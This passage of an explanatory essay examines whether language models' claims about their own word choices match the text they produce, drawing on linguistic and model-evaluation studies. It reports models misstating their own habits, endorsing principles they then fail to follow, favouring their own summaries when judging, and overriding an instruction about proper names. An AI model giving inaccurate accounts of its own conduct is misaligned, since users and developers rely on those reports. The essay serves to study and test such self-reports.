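| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 suggests that much of Llama's apparent inconsistency came from comparisons in which it had no firm preference. Leaving those out limits the stated ranking to preferences the model expressed when it could have expressed none, though it doesn't make the model itself more consistent.

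Many models gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. Changing only the permitted answers can therefore shift the correlation substantially, so the drop in the last row doesn't show that the models acted against their stated values.

The same problem could easily affect words. Suppose a researcher tests 100 pairs of variants, and the model has a firm preference in 40 of them and none in the other 60. Its judgements and its writing agree on all 40. On the other 60, both are effectively random, so they agree about 30 times. The researcher reports about 70% agreement and concludes that the model contradicts itself on about 30 pairs, although none of its real preferences conflict. If the model could answer "either", and did so for those 60 pairs, agreement on the rest would be 100%.

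Nobody appears to have run this comparison on variants. It would matter most for pairs such as "colour" and "color", where "either" is often the best answer. It matters less for minimal pairs, because a model that knows the grammar should prefer the grammatical sentence. A model may still be unsure about difficult pairs, which could explain some of the low consistency there.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make each model's choices in the dilemmas match its stated ranking by including that ranking in its instructions. This helped a few models slightly but made many less consistent, including all the Claude models. If wording works similarly, reminding a model of its own advice may not be enough to make it follow that advice.

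### Which explanations fit together

All five causes could operate in the same model. A small model might fail to understand the question, a post-trained model might have picked up a habit that its advice doesn't reflect, and either might be forced to choose between words when it has no preference. Current evidence is strongest for task demands in small models. Forced choice is a plausible cause of many mismatches between equally acceptable variants, but the direct evidence is about values rather than words. The low consistency of large models on grammar still needs some further explanation. No study has decisively tested the effect of context or of the difference between reading and producing text.

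An experiment could separate the causes by measuring how often a model writes each of two variants in a passage of a given genre, and which one it recommends for the same place in that passage. It should include pairs of variants on which usage guides and ordinary writing differ, such as split infinitives, and pairs on which they agree. The researcher would then change one feature at a time.

| Change to the experiment | Cause, if the mismatch shrinks |
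|---|---|
| Use only models that reliably answer equally complex questions about something easy, such as which of two sentences mentions a dog | Task demands |
| Ask which word suits "a newspaper report like this one" instead of which is better English | Context |
| Replace the post-trained model with its base model | Post-training |
| Show the model two drafts, one with each variant, and have it write a combined version | Reading and producing |
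| Allow the answer "either" and leave out those pairs | Forced choice |

Some of the changes would have to be combined. For example, a base model may be worse at answering questions, so comparing it with its post-trained version is fair only if both pass the easy questions.

Context and role would still be hard to separate, because a prompt that changes the model's role also changes the context. A variation on Marklová and colleagues' method could help. The researcher would calculate the probabilities of both variants in the same passage after three prompts, which would ask the model to write the passage, to rate a passage by somebody else, and to rate a passage it wrote earlier. If the third set of probabilities resembled the first, the supposed author would matter more than the role. If it resembled the second, the difference between reading and producing would be the better explanation.

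## What a model's statements about language can be trusted for

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it always writes "congressperson". Such a statement is evidence of what the chatbot writes only if the statement and the wording come from the same dispositions (tendencies to write one word rather than another), or if somebody has checked the statement against use. In the models that researchers have tested, the link between statements and dispositions is weak, so an unchecked statement is poor evidence of what a model writes.

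### Does the argument hold?

The demand for shared dispositions is too strict, because a statement can be right for other reasons, such as training on articles about chatbots' fondness for "delve". What matters is how much more often a model makes a claim when it is true than when it is false:

strength of a claim = P(claims to use X, if it does) ÷ P(claims to use X, if it doesn't)

A ratio of 1 means that the claim carries no information. Calculating the ratio for a model would take a long list of words, the model's claims about each, and counts of those words in its writing. Without those figures, the argument shows only that the value of an unchecked claim is unknown, not that it is low.

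The evidence for a weak link is also limited, because most of the item-by-item comparisons used open-weight models and few of them concerned variants. Current closed models, which most people consult, might describe their own wording much more accurately. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no writing errors in Sieker and Zarrieß's fruit stories and still misjudged some of the items, so closed models can also misjudge words they use correctly. A lack of tests is no reason to trust a closed model's statements either, and anyone can test one by counting words in its text, which doesn't require access to its probabilities.

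A model's judgements about words mostly match the words it uses where usage is settled. For example, a chatbot that recommends "are" after "the keys" will usually write "are". But people mostly ask about words on which good writers differ, and for those words the match is either weaker or untested.

Finally, the argument for distrust applies to claims such as "I always write 'congressperson'", and to any recommendation that a user takes as a sign of what the model will write. It doesn't apply to "Congressperson is the better word" when that is meant only as a norm, because a norm doesn't predict the model's own usage.

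### People misreport their wording too

People can also misreport how they speak. In Philadelphia and much of the American Midland, speakers use "anymore" in positive sentences to mean "nowadays", as in "Cars are sure expensive anymore". Labov (1996), in *When Intuitions Fail*, describes 12 people who used it freely but gave entirely negative answers when asked about it. One of them, a 58-year-old builder, was so convincing that Labov believed his answers described his grammar accurately. Two weeks later, somebody heard him ask a plumber, "Do you know what's a lousy show anymore?" A woman who said she had never heard the expression had used it earlier in the same interview.

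These 12 speakers are known because of the mismatch, so they don't show how common it is. Trudgill's *Sex, covert prestige and linguistic change in the urban British English* gives rates, though for pronunciation rather than word choice. Trudgill recorded 60 people in Norwich in 1968. He also asked about half of them to listen to words read aloud in different pronunciations and mark the one they normally used. He compared their answers with their casual speech. The table shows the percentage who answered accurately, who claimed a more prestigious pronunciation than they used, and who claimed a less prestigious one.

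| Vowel in | Men: accurate | Men: claimed more prestigious | Men: claimed less prestigious | Women: accurate | Women: claimed more prestigious | Women: claimed less prestigious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tune | 94 | 0 | 6 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| ear | 28 | 22 | 50 | 18 | 68 | 14 |
| road | 34 | 12 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 18 |
| gate | 50 | 22 | 28 | 57 | 43 | 0 |

With only about 30 people, each percentage is rough, but when people misreported their speech, women more often claimed to use the prestigious form and men the local working-class one. Trudgill's explanation is that people report the pronunciation they are aiming at, and that many Norwich men privately valued local speech even though they called their own speech bad.

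Trudgill's figures also show that a speaker's claim to use a form is stronger evidence in some cases than in others. In an earlier test by Labov in New York, 79% of people who pronounced the "r" after vowels said that they did, but so did 62% of those who mostly didn't, a ratio of about 1.3. (Trudgill's text also gives the first figure as 70%, which would make the claim even weaker evidence.) For "tune" in Norwich, 60% of those who used the prestigious form said they did, against 16% of those who didn't, a ratio of about 3.8. If half of all speakers use a form, a speaker's claim to use it raises the probability that they do from 50% to 56% in the New York case and to 79% in the Norwich one.

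Outsiders sometimes give better answers than insiders. In African American English, "She BIN married", with stress on the second word, means that she married long ago and is still married. Labov reports a survey, mostly of university students, that asked whether the sentence implies she is married now. White students with many Black friends or classmates answered "yes" significantly more often than Black students did. Labov suspects that contact with general American English had overlaid the Black students' intuitions. That group of white students had only 23 people, but the result parallels the finding that models predict their own behaviour no better than other models do.

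People do much better when they can see the whole context and only have to decide which variant fits. In *Is syntactic knowledge probabilistic?*, Bresnan gave 19 students 30 passages from telephone conversations. Each passage had two alternative endings, such as "he brought the pony to my children" and "he brought my children the pony", and the students divided 100 points between them according to how natural they sounded. Bresnan already had a statistical model, built from 2,360 real examples, that estimated the probability of each version from features such as whether the recipient was a pronoun.

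The students' ratings rose and fell with those probabilities. Individual students preferred the original speaker's version in 63% to 87% of passages, with an average of about 76%. Always choosing the more common construction would have matched the speaker in 57%. In *Predicting Syntax*, Bresnan and Ford later found that Australians' and Americans' ratings also followed such probabilities. But the students were predicting what somebody else had said, so these results don't show that people can report their own habits.

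Bresnan's second experiment suggests why context matters. Linguists had classed sentences like "Susan whispered Rachel the news" as ungrammatical, although people do write phrases like "whispered me the price". When 20 other students saw such verbs in context and followed by a pronoun, they gave them about the same ratings as undisputed verbs followed by a noun. The linguists had based a general rule on invented sentences of a rare type.

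The builder spoke fluent Philadelphia English whatever he said about it, and a model that misreports its wording may still have a good command of the words. It would also be unfair to demand self-knowledge that people lack. But knowing that people make mistakes too doesn't help someone who relies on the model's report.

Linguists also know more about when people's reports fail than about when models' do. Labov considers people's judgements reliable for the great majority of sentences that linguists cite, but he lists five conditions that make them unreliable. One is a socially dominant norm that overrides the speaker's own. Another is a form whose function conflicts with paying attention to it, such as "bye-bye", which people say constantly on parting but think of as childish. Researchers don't yet have a comparable list for models, but they can still apply Labov's rule that a description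 of the language should follow use where use is more consistent than judgement.

### Advice on correctness

Advice needs to match a norm rather than the model's own writing, and current models match norms fairly well. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine tasks, though not every model on every task. One task used 1,284 instances of "in", "on" and "at" from interviews with advanced Spanish-speaking learners of English. A human annotator had marked each use as right or wrong and corrected the wrong ones. The models' answers matched the annotator's on 87.3% to 93.6% of instances, with Gemini 4 Argon scoring highest.

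Those percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Advanced learners get most prepositions right, and if 85% of these uses had needed no correction, a model that never corrected anything would have scored 85%. The disagreements are therefore more informative than the score. A score of 93.6% leaves about 82 disagreements, and Tichý and colleagues found that few were plain mistakes by either side.

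Most disagreements between Gemini and the annotator came from different standards for what is acceptable. Gemini accepted "I have been in Belfast" and "buy something in McDonald's", which are fine in some contexts. It also left "go in a pub" and "spend so much time in reading a novel" uncorrected, which a learner would probably want to know about. Some of the annotator's corrections reflected only regional differences or taste, such as changing "a tour in the centre of Europe" to "a tour around the centre of Europe". Tichý and colleagues partly blame the original annotation, which had no detailed criteria for what counted as an error. They point out that "accuracy" in such tests means agreement with a fallible person.

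A user can supply the missing criteria by naming the variety, the genre and the style guide, but the model may not apply them. In another task, models were told to modernise the spelling of English texts from 1500 to 1650 and, among other instructions, to leave proper names unchanged. The best run agreed with the human version on 98% of words, but it broke the instruction about names by changing "Iuppyter" to the correct modern spelling, "Jupiter".

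A current model is a reasonable first source for ordinary questions of correctness, particularly if the user says which norm to apply and can look up the answer when it matters. It is least useful for the question "Is this wrong, or just not how you would put it?", because the human annotator was also least reliable on that question.

### Models as informants for linguists

Linguists can ask a model for information about a language, for judgements as evidence of the model's own grammar, or for labels on other people's sentences. The model is much more reliable for some of these uses than for others.

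Models have done badly as a reference work on the world's languages. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned a database of 192 grammatical features into multiple-choice questions, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns in a given language. The database covers 2,660 languages, though no language has an entry for every feature. GPT-4o did best, with 36.7% of its answers right. All the models beat random guessing, but none did better than always giving the most common answer would have. Accuracy was higher for languages with more material online. Newer models may know more than GPT-4o, but a linguist can't assume so for a language with little written about it.

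The dispute about competence extends to whether a model's judgements are evidence of its grammar. Lupyan, who helped defend models' grammar against Dentella and colleagues, argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that judgements are the wrong test: "What counts is use!" His five-year-old speaks well, and nobody concludes that the child doesn't know English because they can't explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

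This is a good reply to anyone who treats failed judgements as proof that a model lacks grammar, but it doesn't make the judgements better evidence. If use is what counts, a linguist studying a model's grammar should measure its use and treat its judgements as a separate skill. Lupyan's preliminary tests suggest that the skill may be separate. Base models could write implausible sentences but struggled to write ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones on request. The ability to tell meaning from grammar seemed to appear after further training on a small set of instructions that contained no grammar judgements.

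However, a model's use of words isn't always a more accurate measure than its judgements. Large models can choose correctly between two sentences they would rarely write, even when their probabilities favour the wrong one, as Pasternak found with marked stress. A linguist with access to both measures should therefore report both.

Models are much better at labelling other people's sentences. Tichý and colleagues tested whether models could tell Middle English forms of "loaf", "man", "meat" and "son" from similar spellings of other words. The best models exceeded 99% accuracy, while a professor in the field scored 99% and an experienced postgraduate 93%. On the functions of "like" in conversation, the best models reached about 95%, compared with the 98% reported for expert annotators. In these tasks the linguist has supplied the definitions and can check a sample against human labels, so there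 is no need to rely on the model's account of itself.

### Judging and filtering text

Developers also use models to score text or to remove bad writing from training data. High average accuracy can mislead them if the fault they want to remove is rare. Suppose 5% of texts are faulty, and a filter detects 93% of those but also wrongly flags 7% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 texts, it flags 465 of the 500 faulty ones and 665 of the 9,500 good ones, so nearly 59% of the texts it removes are good. If those good texts are mostly in Indian or Nigerian English, the filter also changes which varieties of English the next model learns.

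A filter would be more useful if it could flag doubtful cases. Tichý and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each label. They show one run in which confidence tracked accuracy well enough for a person to use it to find doubtful items and review them, and another in which the model was too confident for its figures to be useful. A developer has to compare a filter's stated confidence with human labels on a sample to find out whether that confidence is useful.

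Running the filter twice reveals some unstable decisions, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. In a test at different temperatures, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled uses of "like" identically in repeated runs at the two lowest settings, but its labels were less accurate than those of other models. At the highest setting, agreement between its runs fell to a kappa of 0.88.

A model's own preferences can also bias its judgements. Peng and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could label a "not X, but Y" contrast as unneeded and still prefer the answer that contained it, and some models rate their own summaries above those written by others. Asking a model to pick the better text may therefore reward the habit that the developer wants to remove. It is safer to ask a narrow question about each use and give examples of what counts as unneeded. A developer can find every text that contains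 "delve" with a simple search, which is faster than using a model and requires no judgement.

### Stated policies about wording

A model may also state a policy, such as "I use gender-neutral job titles", or a developer may put one in the model's instructions. Research on stated and revealed preferences in decisions outside language gives some idea of how reliable such policies are.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared models' stated preferences with those implied by their choices in medical diagnosis. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked separately for the probability that the patient was ill and for a decision to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. From these answers they estimated how many times as bad as a false alarm a missed illness was, judging by each model's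 choices. Then they asked the models to state that ratio.

If r is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and deferring isn't an option, diagnosing is the cheaper choice when

probability of illness > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

If a model's stated judgement is that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should diagnose a condition once its probability reaches 10%. If it diagnoses only at 25% or above, its choices imply that a miss is three times as bad.

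All the models struggled to describe the trade-off behind their decisions and to adopt a different one on request. Yet their choices were substantially, though imperfectly, consistent. The most relevant point for wording is that a model can have a fairly stable habit and still misreport it.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, studied a wider range of preferences, including fairness, risk and moral choices. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases, then gave the models concrete scenarios, and measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed it. The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now superseded. For example, a model that endorsed a principle in 90% of paraphrases and followed it in about 53% of scenarios would have a difference of 0.37.

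One of their general questions is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. The matching scenario reads "The nurse walked into the room. What did _ say?" and offers only "she" and "he". A model that would have written "they" can't do so, so the format may create some of the mismatch, as it did with the forced choices in Mahajan and colleagues' study of values. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and in the matching scenario the model chooses a partner as "Peter". The answer to the general question is a belief about what people do, not a preference, so the model can choose differently as "Peter" without contradicting it.

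The study by Yamin and colleagues is better evidence because the stated ratio and the decisions concern the same trade-off. It supports testing a model's stated wording policy against the text the model produces. Similarly, models told to avoid em dashes still used some. A newspaper that needs "congressperson" every time should search the finished text for "congressman", even if the model's stated policy is to avoid it.

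### Checking a claim against use

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test what it claims about its wording, in four steps.

1. Ask for a forecast ("Which word would you write in a news report about a vote?"), not for the better word. Repeat the question in new conversations, change the order of the options and allow "either" as an answer.
2. In separate conversations, request texts that need the word, without mentioning it. For "congressperson", the prompts could ask for reports that quote an invented member of Congress whose gender they don't reveal. The conversations must be separate because, as Gu and colleagues warn, a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said in the same chat.
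3. Count how many texts use each variant, and how many use neither.
4. Give the result as a percentage with an interval that shows the uncertainty from sampling.

The texts that use neither word are easy to forget. Labov discusses a collection of 490 observed uses of stressed BIN. The collection couldn't show how often speakers could have used the word but didn't, so he couldn't tell how well people's judgements matched their speech.

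Suppose a model says that it always uses X. Of 250 texts, 50 avoid both words, 160 use X and 40 use Y. Y's share of the 200 texts that contain one or the other is 20%. A standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.2), n is the number of texts (200) and z is 1.96. The result is about 15% to 26%. A single Y was enough to refute "always", but the interval shows how far the claim is from the truth. Even if none of the 200 texts had used Y, the upper limit would have been about 2%, so the model might still use Y in one text out of 50.

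The unit should be the text, because a writer who has used "congressman" once will tend to repeat it, and five uses in one report aren't five independent choices. The same applies to texts from the same prompt. If the 200 texts came from only ten prompts, with 20 texts each, their effective number would be

effective n = n ÷ [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

where m is the number of texts per prompt and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.2, the 200 texts are worth about 42, and the interval widens to about 11% to 34%. Two hundred different prompts would avoid this problem.

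Showing that a model overuses a phrase takes more text and a human baseline. Models reportedly use "testament to" 222 times per million words, so 200 model-written texts of 300 words each would contain about 13 uses. The same amount of human writing would be expected to contain fewer than one. For a rarer phrase, 200 texts may contain too few uses to tell whether models overuse it.

The count holds only for the model version, instructions and temperature it was made with, so a developer who changes any of them has to count again.
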